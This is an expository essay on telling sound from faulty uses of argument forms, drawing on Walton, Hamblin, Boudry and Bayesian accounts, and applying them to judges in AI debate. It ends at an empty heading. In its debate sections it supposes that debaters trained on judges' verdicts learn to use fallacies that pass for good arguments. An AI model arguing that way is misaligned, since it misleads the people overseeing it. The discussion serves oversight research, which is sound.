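# Sound and faulty uses of the same argument form, and whether judges of AI debates can tell them apart

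## What counts as a fallacy, and what the judge of an AI debate has to decide

A fallacy is an argument that fails to support its conclusion, though it may appear to. Logic textbooks list fallacies by name, among them the appeal to authority, the faulty analogy and the argument from ignorance, which treats a lack of evidence for a claim as evidence against it. Many of these names describe forms of argument that people also use well. A patient who takes a medicine because her doctor recommends it is relying on authority, and she is usually right to do so.

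Philosophers have long asked what separates good uses of an argument form from bad ones. Since 2018, the question has also mattered to AI debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems. Two systems argue for opposite answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and the judge's verdict can be used to train the debaters. Like human debaters, the systems cite experts, draw comparisons and point to missing evidence, and the judge has to decide case by case which of these arguments deserve weight.

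### Arguments and the support they give

In logic, an argument is a group of statements in which some, the premises, are meant to support another, the conclusion. The support is strongest when the argument is deductively valid, meaning that its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. For example, "Every drug in this class damages the liver; drug A belongs to the class; so drug A damages the liver" is valid. It would be valid even if the first premise were false, because validity depends only on the link between premises and conclusion.

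Most everyday arguments don't guarantee their conclusions. Suppose that nine of the ten drugs in a class damage the liver, and someone concludes that drug A, which is in the class, probably does too. The premises support that conclusion, but a chemist can defeat the argument without disputing either of them, by reporting that A lacks the harmful part of the molecule. Arguments that support their conclusions but can be defeated by further information are called defeasible. A good one creates a presumption, which is a conclusion to accept until someone gives a reason against it. All defeasible arguments are deductively invalid, so a test for validity cannot separate the good ones from the bad.

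### Hamblin's complaint about the textbooks

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* treats eighteen fallacies from Irving Copi's *Introduction to Logic* (1961) as the traditional core. Copi defined a fallacy as "a form of argument that seems to be correct" but is not, which puts the fault in the form. The stock examples are easy to reject. One speaker rejects Thompson's plan for the wetlands because Thompson was arrested for hunting without a licence. Another argues that a nation with new weapons will want to use them, as a child with a new toy wants to play with it. It is harder for a student who has learned the name and the example to judge another argument of the same form, which may be sound.

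In *Fallacies* (1970), the philosopher Charles Hamblin reviewed the textbooks of his day and judged their "standard treatment" of fallacies to be "as debased, worn-out and dogmatic a treatment as could be imagined" (quoted in course notes from McMaster University). The textbooks defined a fallacy as an argument that seems to be valid but is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, taken strictly, this definition excludes begging the question, where a premise already assumes the conclusion, because that argument is valid. It also counts good non-deductive arguments as fallacies whenever they happen to look valid.

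Hamblin also thought formal logic was the wrong tool. As Johnson (2011) reads him in *The Coherence of Hamblin's Fallacies*, he saw formal logic as impersonal and free of context, while fallacies depend on who is speaking, to whom, and at what point in an exchange. He therefore proposed to study dialogues with explicit rules and a running record of each speaker's commitments, and to explain fallacies as breaches of those rules. Textbooks have been slow to change. Hitchcock (2023), in *Textbook treatments of fallacies*, asked whether six textbooks that had each reached at least ten editions had improved on what Hamblin described, and answered "not much".

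Later theorists drew the moral that the listed forms are often reasonable. Lander University's *Nature of Fallacy*, a set of lecture notes, quotes Douglas Walton to this effect, along with Stephen Toulmin and two co-authors, who hold that an argument can be fallacious in one context and sound in another. The notes also quote an objection from Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst: if every case needs examining on its own merits, there can be no adequate theory of fallacies, only a pile of rulings. The objection has force against anyone who excuses a fallacy by pleading special circumstances. It loses much of that force if the circumstances that matter are the same for every argument of a given form. For a personal attack, as Lander University's notes observe, the thing to settle is always whether the person's character or situation bears on the claim. Walton and others worked this idea out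 by attaching standard questions to each argument scheme, that is, to each reusable pattern of everyday inference. An instance that can answer its questions is a sound use of the scheme, and one that fails at least one of them is a faulty use. ("Sound" here does not have its technical meaning in logic, where a sound argument is a valid one with true premises.)

### Debate as a way to supervise AI

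Three OpenAI researchers, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* to address a limit on human supervision. People can train a system by showing it what to do or by rating what it has done, but some answers contain flaws too subtle for the rater to find. Debate gives a second system an incentive to find them.

In the simplest version of AI debate, two systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner as instructed, for example by choosing the system that said the most useful true thing. The reward is zero-sum, and each system learns to maximise its chance of winning. The systems train by self-play, the method programs used to master Go.

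In the paper's example, two debaters are asked where to go on vacation. One answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge does not need to have thought of passports beforehand, or to hear every consideration about beaches and weather. If both debaters are strong, each has chosen its best line of attack, so the single line of argument the judge sees is evidence about all the others.

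All this depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They hope that, if this holds, both debaters will do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. They treat the claim as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting, and support it with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require.

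In a formal model of debate, the human judge is replaced by an algorithm H that must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. Without debaters, H can settle the questions in the class P. If one system supplies a statement x for H to check, the answer is yes when ∃x H(q, x) = 1, meaning that some x passes the check. This gives the class NP, which includes P. If an opponent can reply with y, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, meaning that some opening statement passes the check whatever the opponent replies. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle the questions in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

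Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a claim too large to check directly. Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and subtraction and test that one number for primality.

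The result depends on that last test coming out right. H is an algorithm that cannot be swayed by rhetoric or confused, and the debate has narrowed the dispute to something it can check. A person who hears that an expert considers a drug safe has no comparable procedure, only a defeasible argument to weigh. Irving and colleagues say that the complexity results are only analogies. Their original framework also assumed that the honest debater could simulate a deterministic AI system for an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which a polynomial number is enough, even for systems that behave randomly. These protocols reduce the honest debater's work but do not help a person decide how far to trust an expert.

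The central claim is also about debaters who play optimally. But *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), an experiment in which humans debated questions about short stories, notes that even strong debaters make mistakes, such as misreading the story. Self-play training, once only a proposal, has now been used with language models, as in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024).

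To find out what the opponent contributes, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer before the judge. The answer may be right or wrong, and nobody rebuts it. If a consultant cites an unqualified expert, only the judge's own suspicion stands in the way. In a debate the other side has an incentive to point out the missing qualification. (How accurate judges are under the two methods is the subject of a later section.)

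### A debate about drug A

The examples from here on come from an invented debate between two AI systems about whether drug A damages the liver. One system, the defender, argues that it does not, and the other, the critic, argues that it does. Between them they make five moves, each of which has a sound and a faulty version.

| Move | Sound use | Faulty use |
|---|---|---|
| Defender: "No trial has found damage." | Large trials tested liver function for two years and would very probably have revealed damage. | The trials lasted two weeks, or nobody tested liver function. |
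| Critic: "The related drug B caused damage." | The liver turns both drugs into the same toxic by-product, and that by-product did the harm. | The two drugs treat the same illness, but B did its harm through an ingredient that A lacks. |
| Defender: "The regulator's toxicologist calls it safe." | She specialises in liver toxicity and has read the full trial data. | She specialises in skin reactions and has read only a summary. |
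| Critic: "She is paid by the maker." | The judge has only her word to go on, so a motive to shade it matters. | Her data are public and independent laboratories get the same result, whoever pays her. |
| Defender: "My opponent has not produced one case." | The critic claimed that A has already injured patients, and had access to the case reports. | It was for the defender to show that A is safe, and this remark stands in for the evidence. |

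The textbook names for the first four are argument from ignorance, analogy, appeal to authority and *ad hominem* (an argument directed at the person). The fifth concerns the burden of proof, which requires one side to support its claim or lose the point. It resembles the first because both rely on something missing, but in the fifth this is support the opponent was obliged to give the judge, rather than something investigators have failed to find.

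In every row, the quoted words are the same in both versions. The versions differ in a fact about the trials, the chemistry, the toxicologist or the task the judge has set, so a judge who sees only the quoted sentence cannot know which version it is. In a debate, the critic can supply the missing fact, for example that the trials lasted two weeks, but the judge must then see why two weeks is too short. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one.

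The toxicologist's case also shows the difference between three easily confused abilities. The first is recognising the form of the argument, here the defender's appeal to authority, which doesn't establish whether the claim about drug A is true. The second is judging whether the defender has used the form well, which takes knowledge of the toxicologist's field and of what she read. The third is reaching the right verdict. A sound use of the form can still support a false conclusion, since a qualified toxicologist may be mistaken, and a judge who misweighs her testimony may still get the answer right because of the trials.

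### Two errors and what they teach

A judge can mistakenly accept a faulty use of an argument form or reject a sound one. When the judge's verdicts are the training signal, these mistakes teach the debaters to use faulty arguments or avoid sound ones.

The first error teaches a model that faulty uses win. If judges accept the skin specialist as readily as the liver specialist, the defender has no reason to look for the liver specialist, and a debater with a false answer to defend can always find somebody with a title. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) argues that the judge's verdict is a debater's only incentive to tell the truth, so a judge who is open to convincing but fallacious reasoning will lead the AI to use it. Irving and Askell expected debate to add to a strong judge's reasoning power but magnify a weak judge's biases. They suspected that debate works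 only when the judge is above some threshold of ability, though they called this model only intuition, and they did not know whether people are above it. They proposed experiments to find out, with humans as both debaters and the judge.

Dismissing a sound use does harm that is harder to notice. The defender learns to leave out the toxicologist even when she is the best evidence available, and the critic learns that calling an argument an appeal to authority is an easy way to defeat it. Calling a sound use fallacious is over-flagging, and teaching people about fallacies may encourage it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Hitchcock worries that such teaching makes students so critical that they see fallacies where there are none. J. Anthony Blair replied that it can work if students also learn why each fallacy is a fallacy, but he has since come to favor leaving fallacies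 out of introductory courses.

A judge could avoid the first error by rejecting every appeal to authority, but would then reject the sound ones too. Hinton (2021) points out that education, medicine and the division of labour all rest on such appeals, and someone who cannot read trial data has little else to go on about drug A. This judge would also not have learned to tell sound appeals from faulty ones. Discrimination is how much more weight a judge gives to sound uses of a form than to faulty uses of it. Suppose that judges give each appeal a weight between 0 and 1. A judge who rejects every appeal averages 0 for both sound and faulty uses, and one who believes every expert averages 1 for both, so each has a discrimination of 0. A judge who averages 0.8 for sound uses and 0.3 for faulty ones makes mistakes of both kinds but has a discrimination of 0.5.

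Only the third judge gives a debater any reason to prefer the liver specialist to the skin specialist. But on a test containing only faulty appeals, the judge who rejects everything would get a perfect score and the third would look worse. A fair test has to pair each faulty argument with a sound one of the same scheme, topic and length, and measure the difference in how the judge treats them.

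## How argument schemes and critical questions separate sound from faulty uses

A test that pairs sound arguments with faulty ones needs a way to tell them apart. The best-known method comes from Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher who worked on it from the 1980s until his death in 2020. Walton catalogued argument schemes and attached standard questions to them, which he called "critical questions". He took the idea of attaching questions to schemes from Arthur Hastings's 1963 doctoral thesis.

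### From premises to presumption

Walton, Reed and Macagno (2008), in *Argumentation Schemes*, illustrate the method with two hikers in Banff, Bob and Helen. Bob points to marks on the trail and says they look like bear tracks, so a bear must have passed. This is an argument from sign. One premise describes the case (there are tracks here), and the other is a generalisation that allows exceptions (tracks like these usually mean that a bear has passed). If Helen accepts both premises, she has to accept the conclusion provisionally. She may then ask a critical question, such as whether something else would explain the tracks better. If Bob answers well, the argument regains its original weight, but if he has no adequate answer, it lapses and Helen is free to doubt that a bear passed.

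In the meantime, Helen accepts the claim as a presumption. J. Anthony Blair, in *Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning* (1998), explains that Walton placed presumptions between assertions, which the speaker must support, and assumptions, which need no support. Whoever accepts a presumption takes on the burden of rebutting it.

Blair admires Walton's project but thinks Walton made presumptions sound too tentative. In Blair's example, a doctor who knows arthritis well and has examined a patient's arthritic knee from the inside prescribes ibuprofen. The prescription follows standard practice, and nothing about the patient counts against it. New information could overturn the presumption that the patient should take the drug, but until then there is no room for reasonable doubt. A judge who takes "defeasible" to mean "weak" will give some very good arguments too little weight.

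### The toxicologist and the six questions

Walton (2010), in *Why Fallacies Appear to be Better Arguments Than They Are*, sets out the scheme for expert opinion:

- Major premise: source E is an expert in a subject domain that contains proposition P.
- Minor premise: E asserts that P is true.
- Conclusion: P is true.

In the debate about drug A, E is the regulator's toxicologist and P is the claim that the drug does not damage the liver. The scheme has six critical questions.

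| Critical question | Applied to the toxicologist | What defeats the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise: how credible is E as an expert? | What are her training and record? | The question alone, if the defender cannot answer |
| Field: is E an expert in the field that P is in? | Does she specialise in the liver or the skin? | The question alone, if the defender cannot answer |
| Opinion: what did E assert that implies P? | What exactly did she call safe? | The question alone, if the defender cannot answer |
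| Trustworthiness: is E personally reliable? | Does she have a motive to shade her opinion? | Evidence of bias or dishonesty |
| Consistency: does P agree with what other experts assert? | Do other liver specialists disagree with her? | Evidence of what the others say |
| Backup evidence: does E's assertion rest on evidence? | Has she read the trial data? | The question alone, if the defender cannot answer |

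A liver specialist who has read the full data does well on the field and evidence questions. The skin specialist fails the field question, and the summary she read is weak support for any claim. Both versions leave the opinion question unanswered, because the defender reported only that the toxicologist "calls it safe". Regulators approve some drugs that occasionally injure the liver because the benefits outweigh the risk. If the toxicologist meant that drug A is safe enough to sell, her statement does not imply P. The defender needs to quote her exact words to settle what she meant.

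The last column shows whether asking a question is enough to defeat an argument. In the hiking example, pranksters could have planted the tracks, but Walton and colleagues hold that it remains reasonable to conclude that a bear passed unless there is evidence of trickery. Walton likewise divides the six questions by whether the critic needs evidence. Anyone who cites an expert assumes that she is credible, works in the right field, said what the speaker reports and had evidence for it, so the speaker must defend these assumptions if asked. Nobody assumes that an expert is dishonest or disagrees with her colleagues, so a critic who suggests either must provide evidence.

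If a judge ignores this division and lets "Can we really trust her?" count against the defender as heavily as "What has she read?", a critic can discredit any expert by insinuation. If the judge counts neither question until the critic has proof, the defender can cite the skin specialist without revealing her field. The division also doesn't limit how many questions the critic can ask, because each answer is a new claim that the critic can question. When each side has only a few short statements, a critic could use up the defender's space on points that nobody seriously doubts, because asking takes less space than answering.

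### What a quick reading misses

Walton also tries to explain why people accept the skin specialist. In his account, much everyday reasoning relies on heuristics, rules of thumb that give a fast answer from little information. One of them is to defer to any expert opinion. Someone who follows it goes straight from "an expert says P" to "P", a shortcut Walton calls a parascheme. The shortcut leaves out the generalisation that experts are usually right and all the conditions that the critical questions cover. The resulting argument looks good because its stated premises are the same as those of a good argument.

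Such shortcuts are often reliable. Walton borrows an example from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues, in which a doctor must quickly sort heart attack patients by risk. A patient whose systolic blood pressure is below 91 is classed as high risk. Among the rest, anyone under 62.5 years old is classed as low risk, and for older patients the doctor also checks whether the heart is beating more than 100 times a minute. This procedure classifies patients more accurately than some complex statistical methods. Walton therefore faults reliance on a shortcut only when the conditions it skips are doubtful and there is time to check them.

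Walton's example of a film star who recommends a skin cream for acne shows which failures he counts as fallacies. If an advertiser presents her as an expert and she isn't one, a stated premise is false, and Walton hesitates to call that a fallacy. If she is an expert in some other field, the fault is in an unstated assumption, and "fallacy" fits better. By this standard the appeal to the skin specialist is a fallacy, even if everything the defender said about her is true.

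Walton takes a more serious view of speakers who block the questions. For example, a speaker cites medical opinion and, when a listener questions it, asks whether the listener is a doctor. Even if the listener is not, the listener's question remains unanswered, and the speaker is treating a defeasible argument as if it were beyond challenge. Walton distinguishes errors of reasoning, which he calls paralogisms, from unfair tactics, which he calls sophisms. A judge who only wants to know whether drug A is safe can ignore the speaker's motives, because the appeal to the expert is equally unsupported whether the speaker reasoned badly or argued unfairly.

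The analysis also applies to the defender's remark that no trial has found damage. A hasty listener goes from "nobody has found damage" to "there is no damage" without checking that the trials would have found damage if there were any. Walton presents his explanation as a hypothesis, which he supports with examples rather than experiments. If it is right, judges should be better at telling sound uses from faulty ones when they have time, and some prompting, to check the conditions that the shortcut skips.

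### Attacks on the source, and slippery slopes

A critic who objects that the drug's maker pays the toxicologist turns the trustworthiness question into a separate argument. Textbooks call it a circumstantial *ad hominem*, because it concerns her circumstances rather than her character. Walton's catalogue lists bias separately and reserves "circumstantial" for attacks on people whose conduct conflicts with what they say, such as a mother who smokes but tells her child not to. Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015) quote his scheme for such cases in *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious* and find it unwieldy. Its premises are that a person argues for a claim, that her actions or circumstances commit her to the opposite, and that someone has questioned her sincerity. Its conclusion is only that her argument becomes less plausible.

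The charge about payment works much like the charge of inconsistency, but it cites a financial interest instead. The critic argues that people tend to favour those who pay them, the maker pays the toxicologist, and so her word deserves less weight. The judge has to ask whether the critic has evidence of the payment and whether the case for drug A depends on her word. It hardly does once independent laboratories have confirmed her result. If she has only published her data, the case still depends partly on her word because, as Boudry and colleagues point out, readers must trust researchers not to have omitted or manipulated anything. Even when the charge is sound, it gives the judge a reason to discount her testimony but no reason to think that the drug is harmful.

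In one real case, the psychologist Daryl Bem published data that seemed to show paranormal abilities. Many sceptics distrusted the results before looking at them closely, because they knew he was sympathetic to the paranormal. Other researchers then failed to replicate the results and found major flaws in his methods. Boudry and colleagues think the early suspicion was a reasonable motive for checking, though the evidence against the claim came from the checks.

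In a slippery slope argument, a speaker opposes a first step on the ground that it will lead by stages to disaster. Walton lists four schemes of this type. In the causal version, the premises are that someone proposes a first step, that this step would plausibly lead to a second and so on along a chain, and that the last event would be terrible. The conclusion is that nobody should take the first step. The critical questions are which links the speaker has supplied, which are missing, and where the chain is weakest.

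Suppose the critic warns that approving drug A on the present evidence will lead the regulator to accept weaker evidence for the next drug, and weaker still for the one after, until untested drugs reach patients. The warning would be strong if the law required the regulator to hold each new drug to the lowest standard it had accepted before. If the regulator judges every application afresh, the first step fails. A long chain is weak even when every step is plausible. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all five happen is only about one in three.

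### A proper move in the wrong dialogue

Even a sound version of that warning would not help the judge, because it is about whether to approve drug A, and the judge has to decide whether the drug damages the liver. Walton thought many fallacies arise this way, when a speaker in one type of dialogue makes a move that suits another. He sorted dialogues by purpose. In an inquiry, the participants try to establish what is true; in a deliberation, they decide what to do; in a negotiation, each side bargains for what it wants. A union may properly threaten a strike during a negotiation over pay, but the threat is not evidence that the company's accounts are wrong.

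A judge has more to check than the scheme and its critical questions. Blair describes three levels of criticism in Walton's theory: a critic can fault the argument itself, its relevance at that point in the exchange, or the type of dialogue under way. *Defeasible reasoning and informal fallacies* (Walton, 2011) accordingly treats some traditional fallacies as reasonable arguments when they are part of a properly conducted dialogue.

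AI debate is hard to place in this scheme because the debaters' purpose is to win, while the judge's is to find out what is true. Boudry and colleagues use televised presidential debates to raise a similar difficulty for a rival theory, which defines a fallacy as any move that hinders two people from resolving a disagreement. Candidates don't go on television to resolve their disagreements, so the theory would count most of what they reasonably do there as fallacious. The format of AI debate likewise leads the judge to expect each debater to select evidence that favors its own side. The judge can accept this as normal advocacy and still give weight only to arguments that bear on the truth of the answer.

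Dialogue types also leave much bad reasoning unexplained. A person thinking alone can draw the wrong conclusion from a sequence of events, and two arguments of the same form can differ greatly in strength even at the same point in the same discussion.

### Whether a scheme justifies belief

Walton collected his schemes largely from actual arguments. As Blair observes, the fact that people often argue in a certain way does not show that their premises support their conclusions. Blair also asks how anyone could know that a list of critical questions is complete.

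Lumer (2022) makes the first of these points most forcefully in *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes*. He examined the 104 schemes and sub-schemes in the 2008 catalogue and asked whether meeting their conditions guarantees a conclusion that is true, close to the truth or probably true. By his count, 79 fail. Eighteen of these, including expert opinion, need only simple additions, mostly a statistical premise and the conditions that the critical questions raise. Another 57, including nearly all the schemes for analogy, are harder to repair, and the remaining four contain a false premise. These counts depend on one philosopher's classification. His test is also harsh on Walton, who never meant the premises to be sufficient without the critical questions, although 49 of the 104 schemes have no critical questions.

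Walton and his co-authors argue that schemes should persuade a reasonable person because an argument that fits a scheme shifts the burden of proof. Someone who then accepts the premises but refuses the conclusion, without giving a reason, is being illogical. Lumer finds this circular, because they never explain why the refusal would be illogical. Shifting the burden might be like a chess move, defined by the rules of the game but unconnected to truth.

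He also denies that dialogue can make an argument good. A gullible listener may accept an argument that a clever one rejects, but the argument is the same. People also assess arguments with nobody there to reply, as when they read long-dead authors. When a critic does find an error, the exchange only reveals a flaw that the argument already had.

This objection matters a good deal in AI debate. If the critic never asks about the toxicologist's field, Walton's rule, taken literally, lets the presumption in favor of the skin specialist's claim stand. Lumer's view avoids that result, because a use is sound or faulty whether or not anybody asks the questions, and the debate is a way for the judge to find out which. But on this view, a judge can't settle the matter by checking which questions went unanswered in the transcript.

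Lumer does think critical questions are useful, because they direct attention to the places where arguments of a given type usually fail. But he wants general principles from logic, probability theory or decision theory to justify the conclusion. He illustrates this by rebuilding Walton's scheme for a source in a position to know. He adds the premises that honest sources of this kind are right about 95% of the time and that the listener has no better information. The conclusion is then that the claim has a probability of 0.95.

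Walton had rejected this kind of reconstruction because two equally qualified sources can contradict each other, and a claim and its denial cannot both be 95% probable. Lumer replies that once the second source has spoken, the listener has better information, so the original argument no longer applies. This removes the contradiction but doesn't much help a judge who has heard two experts disagree. The reconstruction also requires someone to find out whether 95% is the right figure.

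### The fallacy fork

Boudry and colleagues doubt that better schemes can rescue the idea of a fallacy. They pose a dilemma they call the fallacy fork. If a theorist defines a fallacy strictly, as an inference presented as proof of its conclusion that plainly isn't, then fallacies are certainly bad, but hardly anyone commits them outside textbooks. If the theorist loosens the definition to cover arguments that only make their conclusions plausible, real examples are easy to find, but many of them are reasonable, and the definition gives no way to tell these from the rest.

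Their leading example is *post hoc ergo propter hoc* ("after this, therefore because of this"), the supposed fallacy of inferring that one event caused another because it came first. Suppose someone takes a homeopathic pill for a cold and feels better three days later. If she concludes that the pill must have cured her merely because she recovered afterwards, she commits the strict version of the fallacy. Boudry and colleagues think that even committed homeopaths reason more cautiously than this, since they don't credit the pill with unrelated later events such as the next day's sunrise. Believers infer that the pill probably helped, relying on a background belief that such pills can act on a cold.

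Someone who eats a mushroom, feels sick a few hours later and blames the mushroom is using the same form as the loose version of the homeopathy argument: B came after A, so A probably caused B. But this inference is sensible, because some mushrooms contain toxins that cause nausea. Homeopathic remedies are so dilute that, unless chemistry is badly wrong, they can't produce the claimed effect.

The strength of the inference also depends on how likely the outcome was anyway. Colds clear up without treatment, so a recovery after three days is weak evidence for any remedy. A patient's recovery from a normally lethal disease while trying an unorthodox therapy is worth investigating, even if the investigation finds nothing. The mushroom is less likely to be the cause if the person who ate it is prone to airsickness and is sitting in a plane that has just taken off. How much evidence is needed also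 depends on the practical stakes. Slight evidence justifies refusing a second mushroom, since refusing does almost no harm and eating it could be dangerous.

These considerations could easily become critical questions about mechanism, prior likelihood and stakes. Boudry and colleagues expect that response and argue that once a theorist has added all the relevant conditions, those conditions separate sound arguments from faulty ones, and naming the fallacy adds nothing. Walton attributed errors in *post hoc* reasoning to "leaping too quickly" to the conclusion, but his critics reply that this leaves almost everything unexplained.

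Boudry and colleagues add that fallacy labels are easy to abuse. Climate change deniers accuse scientists of the *post hoc* fallacy for attributing warming to carbon emissions, and a prominent creationist has accused evolutionary biologists of appealing to authority. Boudry and colleagues would keep fallacy theory but stop accusing people of fallacies. When a speaker attacks an opponent's character, for instance, the listener should ask what would have to be true for the character to matter, and let the speaker explain. In practice, this is very close to asking Walton's critical questions.

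### Replies to the fork

The dispute over whether real people commit fallacies predates the fork. *Four Reasons There are No Fallacies?*, a reply to earlier doubters, defines a fallacy as a mistake in reasoning that is characteristically deceptive and occurs with some frequency in real arguments. Under that definition, an error that nobody makes is not a fallacy, however bad it would be, so the claim that a supposed fallacy is rare is a serious objection.

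The physician and sceptic Steven Novella answered Boudry in *Are Logical Fallacies Useful?* (2017). Novella accepts that the fork exists but denies that it makes the concept of a fallacy useless. He compares the problem to height, where some people are plainly tall even though no sharp line separates tall from short. In his experience, most fallacies in real disputes occupy a "sweet spot" between the two prongs, where the speaker qualifies a bad argument enough to make it sound reasonable but not enough to make it reasonable. Novella mentions UFO enthusiasts who can't identify a light in the sky and conclude that it is an alien spacecraft, and patients who feel better after acupuncture and credit the needles. He warns against playing "gotcha" with fallacy names and recommends using them mainly to check one's own thinking. He also reports that Massimo Pigliucci, one of Boudry's two co-authors,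 disagrees with Boudry's final conclusions.

Boudry responded in *Skeptical Inquirer* in January 2018 that his critics had told him fallacies were everywhere but had hardly bothered to produce any. Novella had accused him of seeing twilight and concluding that day and night don't exist. Boudry replied that the textbooks define night crisply, but anyone who goes outside finds mostly twilight. He contrasted fallacies with pseudoscience, a concept he is happy to keep because, despite its blurred edges, it has clear real examples such as astrology and homeopathy. Novella had given some examples of fallacies, but most of them described a type of argument that believers make, without quoting anyone. Boudry could therefore still be right to suspect that the actual arguments were more careful.

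In *The Fallacy Fallacy*, a more recent essay in Persuasion, Boudry recalls asking his critical thinking students to look for fallacies in newspaper articles and political debates. They began to see fallacies everywhere and to label arguments instead of engaging with them, but most of what they reported turned out not to be fallacious on closer inspection. He dropped the assignment after a few years. This is one teacher's recollection, with no comparison group, so it can't show how much the teaching contributed to the over-flagging.

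Neither side has measured how often clear fallacies occur. Boudry relies on searches he and his students did, and Novella relies on years of arguing with believers. A fair count would need a sample of real arguments and judges who knew each subject well enough to say which inferences were reasonable. In AI debates, trouble seems more likely in Novella's sweet spot, because a debater trained to win should drop any fallacy its judge sees through and keep those that pass for good arguments.

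Boudry has the better case about names. The pill and the mushroom fall under the same Latin label, so a judge can't use the label to decide which inference to accept. But his own treatment of the two shows that people can separate good causal arguments from bad ones, and that they repeatedly rely on the same few considerations to do so. Walton's method needs little more than that. The fork is a stronger objection to the idea that every use is either sound or faulty, since some fall in between. A toxicologist may have read most of the data, or may work in a field close to the right one. A person who often has an upset stomach has some reason to blame the mushroom, but less than someone who is never sick. Critical questions help the judge find these facts, but they don't settle how much a partly satisfactory answer should weaken the argument.

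## How probability measures the strength of an argument whose form is fixed

Critical questions prompt a judge to ask how long the trials of drug A lasted, but they give no way to calculate how much weaker the evidence from a short trial is than the evidence from a long one. Two psychologists, Mike Oaksford and Ulrike Hahn, have tried to measure such differences with probability theory. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) argues that the textbook examples of that fallacy are weak rather than unsound, and that they are weak because of what their premises and conclusions are about. *A bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) then matches circular arguments and slippery slopes with widely accepted arguments of the same structure. On this view, an argument's strength depends on a few probabilities, which are set by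 its content rather than its form.

The account is Bayesian, which means that it treats a probability as a person's degree of belief, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and uses Bayes' theorem to revise it. The prior is someone's belief in a claim before hearing an argument, and the posterior is the belief afterwards. Stated in odds, the theorem is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

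The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true raises even odds to four to one, a probability of 0.8. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

### What a trial that finds no damage is worth

Take the defender's remark that no trial has found damage. Let T be the claim that drug A is toxic to the liver, and let e be a trial result that shows damage. The symbol ¬ means "not", and P(e|T) is the probability of e given T. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, describe a test by two probabilities. Its sensitivity, P(e|T), is the chance that it reveals damage if the drug is toxic. Its selectivity, P(¬e|¬T), is the chance that it shows no damage if the drug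 is harmless. (Medical researchers usually call this specificity.) Bayes' theorem then gives the strength of an argument from a positive result and of one from a negative result:

- Positive test validity: P(T|e) = P(e|T)P(T) / [P(e|T)P(T) + P(e|¬T)P(¬T)]
- Negative test validity: P(¬T|¬e) = P(¬e|¬T)P(¬T) / [P(¬e|¬T)P(¬T) + P(¬e|T)P(T)]

Here P(e|¬T) is 1 minus the selectivity, and P(¬e|T) is 1 minus the sensitivity.

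Suppose the judge is undecided, so the prior for toxicity is 0.5, and the selectivity is 0.95. A two-year trial with regular liver tests might have a sensitivity of 0.9, and so miss a toxic drug one time in ten. If it finds no damage, the judge's belief that the drug is safe should rise from 0.50 to 0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5), or about 0.90. A two-week trial with a sensitivity of 0.2 would miss a toxic drug eight times in ten. With 0.8 in place of 0.1, the same calculation gives only about 0.54, and the difference is due entirely to the shorter trial's lower sensitivity.

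A finding of damage would be stronger evidence than a finding of no damage. Even the two-week trial would have raised the belief that A is toxic to 0.80 if it had found damage, because a harmless drug gives that result only 5% of the time. For an undecided judge, a positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one whenever selectivity is higher than sensitivity and the two add up to more than 1. Oaksford and Hahn argue that many clinical and psychological tests meet these conditions. That would help explain why arguments from ignorance have a bad reputation even though some of them are strong.

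Repeating a poor trial helps only if the repeats are independent. If ten independent trials with a sensitivity of 0.2 all found no damage, they would bring the belief that A is safe to about 0.85. But if the drug takes months to harm the liver, ten two-week trials will all miss the damage for the same reason, and the last nine add almost no evidence.

The standard example of the fallacy is "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't." *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) attributes the argument's weakness to a low prior belief in ghosts and the lack of any test that could detect them. Without such a test, the absence of a disproof is about as likely if ghosts exist as if they don't. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and belief in ghosts should stay at its low starting point.

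The ghost argument also goes from a missing denial to a positive claim, whereas the drug argument goes from missing evidence of damage to the absence of damage. Hahn and colleagues deny that this change of direction is what makes it bad. In their example, someone asks the organiser of a staff picnic whether Smith is coming, and is told that Smith hasn't said he isn't coming. This is a very good reason to expect him if everybody has answered the invitation, but no reason if nobody has answered yet. The argument's strength depends on how complete the record is, a property known as epistemic closure.

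### Changing a belief and ending up with one

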